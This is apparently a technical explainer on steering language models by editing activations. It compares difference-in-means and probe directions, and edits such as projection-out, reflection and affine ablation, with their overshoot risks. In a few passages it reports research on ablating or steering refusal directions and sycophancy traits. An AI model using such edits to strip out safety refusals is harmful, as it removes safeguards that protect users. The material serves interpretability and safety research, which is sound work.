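# Removing or Inverting a Concept Direction in a Neural Network, and the Risk of Overshooting

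## Concept directions and how they are measured

Activation steering methods change how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its training or its prompt. For a trait such as flattery, caution or cheerfulness, the activations for text that shows the trait tend to differ from those for text that doesn't along one fixed direction. An engineer who finds that direction can use it to detect the trait, and can shift the activations along it to change the model's behavior.

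Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and its developers have found a direction in its activations that tracks the flattery. They could remove the activations' component along that direction or reverse it. Either change may produce an assistant that just answers the question, or one that contradicts people for the sake of it. The result depends on where ordinary, unflattering replies sit along the direction and whether its opposite end represents anything.

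### Activations and coefficients

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers rewrites the list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the final version gives the probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta that many steering experiments use, each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. The choice of layer matters because early layers tend to capture grammar and local meaning, while later ones build more abstract content, as Braun (2025) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Experimenters usually look for a character trait near the middle of the stack.

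An activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes, but this made-up example uses only two. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 3) on flattering replies, (1, 3) on plain ones and (1, −1) on harshly critical ones. The arrow from the critical average to the flattering one is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the arrow by 5 gives the concept direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.

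The coefficient of an activation $a$ is its signed length along this direction. A dot product computes it: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Every activation then splits into two parts,

$$a = a_\perp + c\,u, \qquad c = a \cdot u,$$

where $a_\perp$ is whatever lies at right angles to the direction. The flattering average has a coefficient of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The plain average gets 3.0 and the critical one −0.2. The plain replies do not land on zero, and nothing in the arithmetic says that they should.

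The dot product also compares two directions. For arrows of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point opposite ways. In a space with thousands of axes, almost any two random arrows are close to perpendicular. With 2,048 axes, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even a modest cosine is unlikely to arise by chance, though the two directions may still match poorly.

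### What the linear hypothesis claims

Work on concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Braun divides into a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that networks encode some concepts, approximately, as directions, and the strong form extends this to all or nearly all concepts. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Simple classifiers recover directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along those directions changes the matching behaviour. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for current architectures. Part of the evidence against it comes from Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found small networks in which distance along an axis marked different classes of thing, whereas the hypothesis predicts that distance reflects the amount of a single thing.

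Even where the weak form of the hypothesis holds, a concept's direction may change from one context to the next, or overlap with another concept's direction, so that an edit to one affects both. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a scale running from "a lot" to "none" continues past "none" into the concept's opposite.

The labels on the examples do not determine a concept direction by themselves. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment with two pools of questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. The model gave higher probability to the correct answer in one pool and to the wrong answer in the other. The experimenters averaged the "correct minus wrong" differences over 80 question pairs from each pool. In the projection they examined, the two resulting vectors pointed in opposite directions, although the labels meant the same thing in both pools.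 The vector labelled "correctness" had captured something closer to which answer the model already favoured.

### Two ways to find a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Braun measured directions for 36 behaviours, using 250 multiple-choice questions for each. One question for short-sightedness offered a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The model processed each question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The direction for short-sightedness was the difference between the two activations, averaged over all 250 questions.

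The other method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations $a$. A typical probe computes $w \cdot a + b$ and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the probabilities match the labels. The concept direction is then $w$ scaled to length 1.

The difference in means and a probe often give different directions, even from the same labelled activations, because a probe is trained to classify the examples. Suppose the first number in an activation carries the trait plus some noise, and the second carries only the same noise. The averages of the two groups differ only in the first number, so the difference in means is (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). The probe therefore gives heavy weight to a number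 in which the trait does not appear. More generally, a probe tends to discount directions in which examples vary widely within each group, even if the group averages lie far apart there.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured the gap between the difference in means and the probe direction in Qwen3-1.7B, using 549 factual questions that the model had either refused (147) or answered wrongly (402). At the last layer, the two directions had a cosine of 0.46 (an angle of 63 degrees), which is far above the chance level of 0.02 but also far from a single shared direction. The difference in means had 96% of its length in the plane where activations varied most, compared with 47% for the probe direction. When Kazei read each direction out as vocabulary, the probe direction gave almost nothing but the word "as", which is how this model's refusals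 begin ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). The difference in means mixed that opener with words like "current" and "present", so it had picked up some of the subject matter along with the refusal.

That result covers one model and one kind of refusal, but probe weights and the difference in means also disagree in other models and tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes across 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two larger models. The median cosine between the probe weights and a vector nearly identical to the difference in means was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. They also retrained each probe on five overlapping subsets of its data and compared the two versions that agreed least. The median cosine between those versions was 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models for the probe weights, and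 0.99 for the difference in means. The difference in means is therefore more stable, which is a decent reason to prefer it for editing, but it is also more likely to include differences in topic and wording.

A direction that separates the examples well does not necessarily have a strong effect on behaviour, either. Kazei pushed activations along several candidate refusal directions, each time by 0.30 times the usual length of an activation. Pushing along the probe direction made 35% of held-out wrong answers open like a refusal. A direction optimised to produce that opening did so for 100% of them, although its cosine similarity with the probe direction was only 0.22.

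### The "without" examples set the negative end

Every direction of this kind is a contrast, and the label usually names only one side of it. Go back to the invented flattery example. Subtracting the critical average from the flattering one gave (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the plain average gives (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. The two directions have a cosine of 0.6, and they order the replies differently:

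| Average activation | Coefficient, flattering versus critical | Coefficient, flattering versus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering (4, 3) | 4.8 | 4 |
| Plain (1, 3) | 3.0 | 1 |
| Critical (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1 |

Plain and critical replies are indistinguishable along the second direction, and its negative end is unrelated to criticism. A developer could still call either vector "the flattery direction".

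Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, compared directions built by contrasting a concept with its opposite and directions built by contrasting it with neutral text. For example, "This film is wonderful" can be contrasted with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". They built both kinds of direction for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models, took steps of equal length along each, and measured the effect with a classifier trained to tell the two opposing poles apart. Steps along the opposite-pole directions raised the classifier's score for the positive pole by 0.294 on average, compared with 0.055 for the neutral-contrast directions. Some of that gap is due to the set-up, because the classifier was trained on the same distinction that the opposite-pole directions encode.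 Still, in one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, a step towards the "left-leaning" end of a direction built against neutral policy statements slightly lowered the left-leaning score.

The neutral contrast also has an advantage. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much of the same contrast each difference in means recovered on unseen topics. For expressions of depression in Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 23% when the comparison sentences described flourishing, 35% when they described ordinary functioning, and 80% when they stated that the symptom was absent. Perhaps there are more ways to flourish than to lack a symptom, but sentences that state an absence may also be worded more alike.

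Published papers differ on whether the negative examples lack the trait or show its opposite. *Selective Steering* (2026) defines its negative set as prompts in which the feature is absent. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses instructions that elicit the opposite trait. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) builds each personality direction from 200 sentence pairs, one sentence high in the trait and one low, and flips the sign to produce, for example, an unconscientious character. The low-trait sentences at least provide examples of what the flipped direction is meant to represent. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an influential study of traits such as evil and sycophancy (insincere flattery), describes prompts that elicit "opposing behaviors" but gives "evil vs. non-evil responses" as the example, which could mean either.

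Papers use the terms "bipolar" and "unipolar" inconsistently. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a contrast between opposite poles "bipolar", while *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) calls the same subtraction "unipolar" and uses "bipolar" for the average of both poles minus neutral text. This second kind of vector separates opinion from no opinion, so praise and abuse fall on the same side of it. The examples used to compute a vector are a more reliable guide to what it measures than its label, but they can differ in more than the intended trait. One pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter. The pair is meant to represent formality, but the recipient and the medium also change.

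Shared features of this sort can make unrelated directions look alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from five of ten speakers and compared them with directions built from the other five. Across the two groups, "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". When all ten speakers contributed to both directions, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices. A cosine between two concepts is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how well each concept's direction matches itself on fresh examples.

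### Measuring what an edit does

A direction can separate example groups well and still steer badly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of the gap between example groups and the strength of the trait after steering. Braun found that better-separated groups went with more reliable steering, but measured separation relative to the spread within each group, and looked at reliability rather than average strength. Testing a direction therefore requires running the edited model and examining its output.

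Researchers usually measure traits with a judge model, a second language model that reads the replies and scores them. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave each reply one score from 0 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence, and the experimenters chose the layer with the strongest trait among those that kept coherence at 50 or more. Because the trait scale stops at 0, a neutral reply and a hostile one can both score 0 for flattery. A falling score therefore cannot by itself reveal overshoot, meaning an edit that moves the model past neutral towards the opposite trait. Detecting overshoot requires a second scale for the opposite trait, or having a judge compare replies in both directions.

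The measured effect depends just as much on what counts as a success. When Kazei pushed wrong answers towards refusal at 0.9 of the usual activation length, 97% of them opened with refusal wording, but the judge counted only 30% as refusals. The rest began "As of 2024" and then gave an answer.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

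A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. If an edit raises perplexity on ordinary text, it has damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Low perplexity on a model's own output doesn't show that the output is true. The most confident wrong answers in Kazei's data had an average probability of about 0.95 per token, or a perplexity of roughly 1.05.

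MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Experimenters run it before and after an edit to see whether the model's knowledge and reasoning have declined. Anthropic used it to track how much subtracting a trait direction reduced these abilities. MMLU is a coarse check because it doesn't test open-ended writing. In the work that introduced the steering method Braun studied, moderate edits lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while strong edits visibly degraded open-ended writing.

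A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so the control is to repeat the edit along random directions with a push of the same length. Kazei did this with 30 questions that the model normally refused. Pushing away from refusal along the real directions, at about 0.3 times the usual activation length, left 6 to 12 refusals, compared with 29 or 30 along the random directions. At 1.2 times the usual length, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers.

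## Four ways to edit along a direction

Engineers usually weaken a trait along a concept direction $u$ with one of four edits. Each edit changes the coefficient $c = a \cdot u$ of an activation $a$ and leaves the perpendicular part $a_\perp$ unchanged.

| Edit | New activation | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-out | $a - (a \cdot u)\,u$ | $0$ |
| Reflection | $a - 2(a \cdot u)\,u$ | $-c$ |
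| Negative steering | $a - k\,u$ | $c - k$ |
| One-sided flip | $a - (c + \lvert c \rvert)\,u$ | $-\lvert c \rvert$ |

The number $k$ in negative steering is a positive constant that the engineer picks once and applies to every token. The other three edits adjust themselves to the coefficient they find. (Many papers write $h$ for the activation and $r$ or $v$ for the direction, but the formulas are the same.)

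Projection-out, which papers on language models often call directional ablation, deletes the activation's component along $u$. Reflection, also known as a Householder reflection, mirrors the activation across the hyperplane through zero perpendicular to $u$. Negative steering is additive steering with a minus sign.

The one-sided flip is less common and has no settled name. An early version appears in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), which used it to make altered copies of activations that all of its linear probes would classify as negative. The edit reversed the sign of the coefficient along a probe's direction only if that probe had classified the original as positive. Pham and Nguyen (2024) used nearly the same method in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They trained a probe to separate desirable from undesirable activations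 and reflected only the undesirable ones. Because their probe has no offset, "undesirable" means a coefficient on the wrong side of zero, so this step is a one-sided flip towards the desirable side. A learned rotation then adjusts the result.

The formulas for projection-out and reflection only work if the direction has length 1. For an arrow $s$ of length $L$, the edit $a - (a \cdot s)\,s$ multiplies the coefficient by $1 - L^2$, so at $L = \sqrt{2}$ it is a reflection instead of a projection. With the raw arrow (3, 4) from the flattery example, which has length 5, the edit multiplies every coefficient by −24. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling to length 1 as optional when it defines a steering vector. That is fine for addition, but the paper's formulas for erasing and switching a concept require the scaling.

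### The α family

Projection-out and reflection are two settings of a single dial:

$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a \cdot u)\,u, \qquad c' = (1 - \alpha)\,c.$$

Taking the dot product of the first equation with $u$ and using $u \cdot u = 1$ gives the second. Setting α = 1 gives projection-out, and α = 2 gives reflection. At α = 0.5 the coefficient halves, at α = 3 it changes sign and doubles in magnitude, and at α = −1 it doubles without changing sign.

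Several papers use this family of edits with different letters for the dial. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) removes a "dog" direction from recordings at β = 1 and reverses it at β = 2. *MidSteer* also uses β, and describes values above 2 as a switch in which the new concept is stronger than the old one was. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, use α and stay mostly at or below 1. They looked for a direction separating text from images in models trained on both, then weakened it while the models solved text problems. Six of their ten configurations used full removal. Three others used 0.5 to 0.7, because the researchers chose the smallest setting that had a stable effect on spatial problems without damaging everything else.

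Any α above 1 reverses the sign of the coefficient. An engineer who increases α until a judge stops detecting flattery could easily go past 1.

Negative steering falls outside the family because subtracting a constant $k$ is equivalent to using α = $k/c$, which varies between activations. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical problem this causes when removing concepts from image generators. "An angry man" and "a furious man" call for different amounts of anger, and within one picture the anger may be in only a few patches. A constant large enough for the furious man's face is too large for the wall behind him. *CASteer* therefore uses the dot product to set the amount subtracted from each patch. In a picture of the cartoon dog Snoopy, the coefficient along the Snoopy direction was high on the patches showing Snoopy, and in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary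 dog it was low everywhere.

### What the edits do to three inputs

Suppose three activations have coefficients of 4, 1 and −2 along a flattery direction.

| Coefficient before | Projection-out | Reflection | Subtracting 4 | One-sided flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | +2 | −6 | −2 |

Every edit in the table brings the strongly flattering activation to 0 or below. The choice of edit matters for the other two rows.

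Reflection turns −2 into +2. If positive coefficients cause flattery, the edit adds flattery to an input that lacked it, and a developer who tests only on flattering examples will never see this. Similarly, in *MidSteer*, reflecting an image generator's activations to turn horses into motorcycles also turned requested motorcycles towards horses. The one-sided flip avoids this problem by leaving −2 unchanged, although it still sends the most flattering input to the most negative value.

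Negative steering has the opposite fault. The engineer chose to subtract 4 because that takes the worst case to zero. But it also takes the activation at −2, which needed no change, to −6, further from zero than any of the original activations. Subtracting 2 instead doesn't fix this, because it gives 2, −1 and −4. The flattering input keeps half its coefficient, and the last input still ends up furthest below zero.

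Only projection-out gives all three inputs the same coefficient, so it is the only one of the four edits that destroys all the information in the coefficient. After negative steering, the three inputs are still 3 apart and in the same order, so a probe with a shifted offset can separate them as well as before. A reflection reverses the order but keeps the spacing, so a probe with its sign switched also works as well as before. The one-sided flip removes the coefficient's sign but keeps its size. An engineer who wants to stop later layers from using the coefficient has to use projection-out or set the coefficient to some other fixed value, while one who only wants to shift the model's behaviour may leave the differences in place.

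A compact way to write the one-sided edits is

$$c' = c - \beta \max(c, 0),$$

which *RASteer* (2026) gives as the form of the *CASteer* edit. With β = 2 this is the one-sided flip. With β = 1 it is a one-sided removal, and takes 4, 1 and −2 to 0, 0 and −2. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues compared β = 2 with and without the "max" on prompts likely to produce nudity. The unedited generator produced 646 detections of exposed body parts, full reflection left 12, and the one-sided flip left 7. The gap between the two edits is small, perhaps because patches without the concept had coefficients near zero, so that reflecting them changed little. A personality trait in a language model may not behave so conveniently, since plain text need not sit anywhere near zero.

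A one-sided edit also isn't confined to the trait. *RASteer* notes that the update applies to any activation that points partly along the direction, including activations for concepts the user wants to keep.

### Effects on vector length

Because $a_\perp$ and $u$ are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of any activation:

$$\lVert a \rVert^2 = \lVert a_\perp \rVert^2 + c^2.$$

Reflection and the one-sided flip change at most the sign of $c$, so they don't change the activation's length. Projection-out subtracts $c^2$ from the squared length, so it can only shorten the activation. Negative steering changes the squared length by $k^2 - 2kc$, which is positive when $c$ is less than half of $k$, so it lengthens only activations with little or none of the trait.

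If the three activations in the table each have length 10, projection-out shortens them to about 9.2, 9.9 and 9.8. Subtracting 4 instead changes their lengths to about 9.2, 10.4 and 11.5.

Length matters because a trained network has only processed activations of roughly the usual length. Pham and Nguyen measured three open language models and found that activations within a layer had nearly the same length, whether or not the text was truthful. They then added a truthfulness vector at different strengths and measured perplexity on ordinary text. At the recommended strength of 15, perplexity rose from 13.7 to 14.2 in Llama 2 and from 12.0 to 17.1 in Llama 3. At a strength of 50, it reached 134 in Llama 2 and over 4,300 in Llama 3, a level at which a model's output is gibberish. Their own method, which reflects and rotates activations and so preserves their length, left perplexity almost unchanged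 in both models.

Some of the length-preserving method's advantage in that comparison probably comes from editing less. It edited only activations that its probe classified as undesirable, at five layers, whereas the additive method shifted every activation at the places where it acted. Preserving length was also not enough to make an edit useful. With the rotation step switched off, so that undesirable activations were only reflected, Llama 2 scored 30.1% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, compared with 29.6% for the unedited model and 51.8% for the full method.

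Gaintseva and colleagues chose reflection for *CASteer* because it preserves the activation's length, which they argue keeps the rest of the information intact in both absolute and relative terms. All four edits leave $a_\perp$ intact in absolute terms. They differ in relative terms because many language models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. If projection-out shortens an activation from 10 to 9.2, the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains by about 9%. If the removed coefficient is only a tenth of the activation's length, the enlargement is half a percent, which probably doesn't matter much. A very large negative steering vector has a much greater effect. As $k$ grows, the rescaled activation approaches the same vector, pointing along $-u$, whatever the input was.

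Rotation also preserves the activation's length. *Selective Steering* picks a plane in activation space, rotates the part of the activation that lies in the plane by a chosen angle, and leaves the rest unchanged. A rotation can stop partway, whereas a reflection always goes from $c$ to $-c$. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists rotation and reflection as separate techniques, alongside addition and projection.

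Random directions are a fair control for additive steering, but the length formula also shows why they are a weak one for projection-out, where the activation itself sets the size of the edit. In a space with 4,096 axes, an activation's coefficient along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. Projecting that direction out removes roughly 1/4,096 of the squared length, which is unlikely to change the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore used control directions that carried as much of the squared length as their text-versus-image direction. In Chameleon-7B, removing the text-versus-image direction lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 15.2 percentage points more than on symbolic ones, while removing the matched directions gave an average difference of −1.9 points. The effect therefore came from the particular direction rather than the amount removed.

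### Repeated edits and edits at several layers

Projecting out a direction twice has the same effect as projecting it out once, because the first projection leaves no component along it. Reflecting twice restores the original activation. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026), which uses reflections inside networks that process graphs, proves this and also proves that a reflection changes the sign of only one direction and leaves all perpendicular ones fixed. Subtracting $k$ twice subtracts $2k$ in total. A second one-sided flip changes nothing, since the coefficient is already negative or zero.

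Applying an edit from the α family $n$ times multiplies the coefficient by $(1-\alpha)^n$. At α = 0.5, the coefficient shrinks towards zero. At α = 1.5, it also shrinks, but its sign flips with each application. Above α = 2, it grows in magnitude each time. For example, at α = 2.5, three applications turn a coefficient of 4 into −13.5.

This matters in practice once an edit runs at more than one layer. In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A component along $u$ therefore carries forward to later layers unless something cancels it, and those layers can add more of it. Suppose the coefficient starts at 4 and the edit acts on the running total three times, with a layer adding 1 between each edit and the next.

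| Edit | After the first edit | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Projection-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Subtracting 4 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| One-sided flip | −4 | −3 | −2 |

Reflecting the running total at successive layers makes the result depend on whether the number of edited layers is odd or even. *CASteer* applies reflection throughout the network but avoids this problem by reflecting each edited layer's contribution before adding it to the total, so each contribution changes sign only once.

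Constant subtraction accumulates across layers. Subtracting 4 at each of 32 layers subtracts a total of 128, so a constant tuned for one layer is far too large to apply at every layer. Some methods use this accumulation deliberately. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at successive layers so that later layers cannot move the activation back towards its original course.

The made-up example assumes that each layer adds 1 whatever it receives, but what a real layer adds depends on the edited activation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final activation after an additive edit at one layer as a sum of three terms: the original activation at that layer, the added vector, and a remainder containing everything the later layers add after receiving the altered activation. The added vector reaches the end of the network unchanged. The remainder may reinforce or oppose it,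 and the algebra alone doesn't determine which.

After a direction is projected out, later layers may write the deleted component back. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that removing a set of directions for good would mean projecting the stream at every later block as well. Experimenters who want to know whether a model needs a direction therefore usually edit many layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour, but some of it survived even with the coefficient at zero throughout. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) projects at three points in every layer, so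 that no part of a layer can pass the component to the next. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, edit only the middle third of the layers by default. The last three papers all describe their edit as ablation, but a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

Wang and colleagues also remove several directions at once. Removing them one after another can overshoot if they aren't orthogonal. In the made-up example, the two flattery directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the first out of the activation (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). Projecting out the second then gives (−1.44, 1.08), which is a small overshoot because the coefficient along the first direction has dropped from 0 to −1.44. Wang and colleagues avoid this by projecting out, in a single step, the whole subspace that the directions span.

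Engineers can build some of these edits into a model permanently. If a layer computes its output by multiplying by a matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $(I - \alpha\,u u^\top)W$ has the same effect as editing the output each time, with no extra computation when the model runs. Here $u u^\top$ is the matrix that projects an activation onto $u$. Negative steering can be built into the layer's constant offset. The one-sided flip can't be built into either the matrix or the offset, because its effect depends on the sign of the activation's coefficient along $u$.

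### Other meanings of "ablation"

Researchers use "ablation" for any test that disables part of a model to find out what that part does. The part may be a single neuron, a direction, an attention head (which moves information between tokens) or an entire layer (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*). Two of these tests are easy to confuse with projection-out.

Zeroing a neuron sets one number in a list to zero, which is projection-out along a single axis, but a concept direction usually runs across many axes. In the earlier example, the activation (4, 3) has a coefficient of 4.8 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first number gives (0, 3), whose coefficient is still 2.4. Projecting out the direction gives (1.12, −0.84), whose coefficient is zero although neither of its numbers is zero.

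Mean ablation replaces a part's value with its average over some set of inputs. Applied to a whole activation, it gives every input the same list of numbers, so the model loses the subject and the grammar along with the flattery. An engineer can also apply it to the coefficient alone. Coefficients of 4, 1 and −2 have an average of 1, so mean ablation would set all three to 1. Projection-out would set them to 0, which is like zeroing an attention head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zeroing a head differs from mean ablation by splitting the head's output into its average and the input's deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

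Li and Janson call an ablation "total" when the replacement value carries no information about the input. By that definition, projection-out totally ablates the coefficient, and so does replacing it with its average. Reflection and negative steering don't, because the old value can be recovered from the new one.

Total ablation can still give misleading results. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: the model loses information it needed, and the replacement value may act as false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or unlike anything in its training data. To separate these, they searched for the constant that did the least harm. They tested it on parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, in a task that required identifying which of two people in a sentence had received something. For the median component, the best constant caused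 11% as much loss as zero did and 33% as much as the average did. Most of these components' apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the zero itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero arbitrary, with no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. Li and Janson's percentages are for attention heads and larger blocks, so they don't transfer to a single direction. But setting a direction's coefficient to zero can give later layers false information in the same way if ordinary text rarely produces that value.

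## Why zero may not be neutral

Projecting out a direction sets every coefficient along it to 0, but text without the trait may have coefficients well above or below 0. The average coefficient on such text is the direction's neutral level. If that level is far from 0, deleting the component can overshoot even without a sign flip or a badly chosen constant.

Suppose flattering replies average 5 along a flattery direction and plain replies average 3.

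| Edit | Flattering average (5) becomes | Plain average (3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-out | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | −5 | −3 |
| Subtracting 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Setting to 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose flattering replies have an average coefficient of 5 along the flattery direction, and plain replies average 3. Flattery accounts for only 2 of the 5, but projecting out the direction removes all 5. Both kinds of reply end up at 0, which is 3 below the plain average. Subtracting 2 from every reply brings the flattering average down to 3, but it also lowers the plain average to 1. Setting every coefficient to 3 keeps the plain average at 3, although individual plain replies still change (2 and 4 both become 3).

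The neutral level can also be negative. If flattering replies average 1 and plain ones average −1, projecting out the direction moves the flattering replies only halfway to the plain level, and it also moves the plain replies towards flattery.

An engineer can't determine from the concept direction alone whether zero is neutral, and needs to measure the neutral level separately. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts both averages equally, so the difference in means stays the same while all the coefficients change.

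### Ordinary activations sit away from zero

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and decoded each average into words. All three averages gave the same top five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, fantasy gave words like "enchanted" and sports gave words like "victorious". Before the subtraction, a large offset common to all text had hidden the genre. Such an offset also affects cosine similarity, which measures angles from zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) explains that a large enough shared offset gives any two activations a high cosine similarity, whatever they encode.

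Taking the difference in means cancels this offset because both means contain it, but projection-out acts on the raw activation, which still contains the offset.

The difference between zero and a unit's average activation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zeroing a model's grammar-related units with setting them to their average values. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated across grammatical tasks (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

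Zero is sometimes a safer replacement value than the average. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. This may be because many units in such networks output exactly zero for most inputs.

### The affine edit

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that projection-out treats zero as the point where a behaviour is absent, without any justification. They measure activations from a reference point $a_0$ instead:

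$$a = a_0 + (a - a_0).$$

The second term has coefficient $(a - a_0)\cdot u = c - n$, where $n = a_0 \cdot u$. Removing that much of the direction gives

$$a' = a - (c - n)\,u = a - (a \cdot u)\,u + n\,u, \qquad c' = n.$$

This edit deletes the component, then adds back the neutral level. It is called affine because it is a linear map plus a constant. Marshall and colleagues take $a_0$ to be the average activation on examples without the behaviour, which makes $n$ the neutral level. If $n$ is zero, the edit is ordinary projection-out.

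They add one more term so that an engineer can choose how much of the behaviour to leave:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u + n\,u + t\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference in means before scaling to length 1. In the example, $t = 0$ gives a coefficient of 3, $t = 1$ gives 5, and $t = -1$ overshoots to 1. Unlike the multiple in additive steering, $t$ sets the final level and doesn't depend on where the activation started.

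How well the affine edit works depends on its reference examples. In the earlier two-axis example, plain replies had a coefficient of 3.0 along the flattery-versus-criticism direction, and critical replies had −0.2. If an engineer takes the reference point from the critical replies, the edit will set every reply's coefficient to −0.2, which overshoots the plain replies slightly further than projection-out does.

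Using the average of all the activations as the reference point causes a different problem. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that projection-out is the least disruptive affine way to erase a concept if activations average zero and vary equally and independently along every axis. When those conditions don't hold, the least disruptive affine method is LEACE, which preserves the overall average. In the example, that average is 4 if there are equal numbers of flattering and plain replies, so LEACE would raise the plain replies from 3 to 4.

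Marshall and colleagues tested how well the affine edit controls refusal in ten open models. In Llama 3 8B, adding the same vector had different effects on different prompts, whereas a given value of $t$ produced much more consistent behaviour. But values of $t$ slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked better than 0 and 1, so a neutral coefficient didn't guarantee that the model would behave neutrally.

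The clearest failure of projection-out came in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of directly using every earlier token. After projection-out, it produced a jumble of digits, punctuation and word fragments, while the affine edit gave coherent text on the same prompt. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that projection-out made too strong a change in this model, though not in Llama 2. They print only one example and no failure rate, so it is hard to say how often this happens even in this model.

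Later tests don't show a general advantage for the affine edit. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) ran both edits on three small models and divided each edit's effect on its target by its side effects. On biased answers, projection-out had the better ratio in all three models (5.22, 5.61 and 6.88, against 2.00, 4.19 and 2.15). The affine edit did better on refusal in the two models with figures for both edits, and the results on hallucination were mixed. However, projection-out acted at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of the neutral level.

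### Centred ablation

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out exactly what projection-out does at a model's last layer. The activation there goes through only two more steps. The model rescales it to a standard size, then multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. With $D$ axes, projection-out changes the scores to

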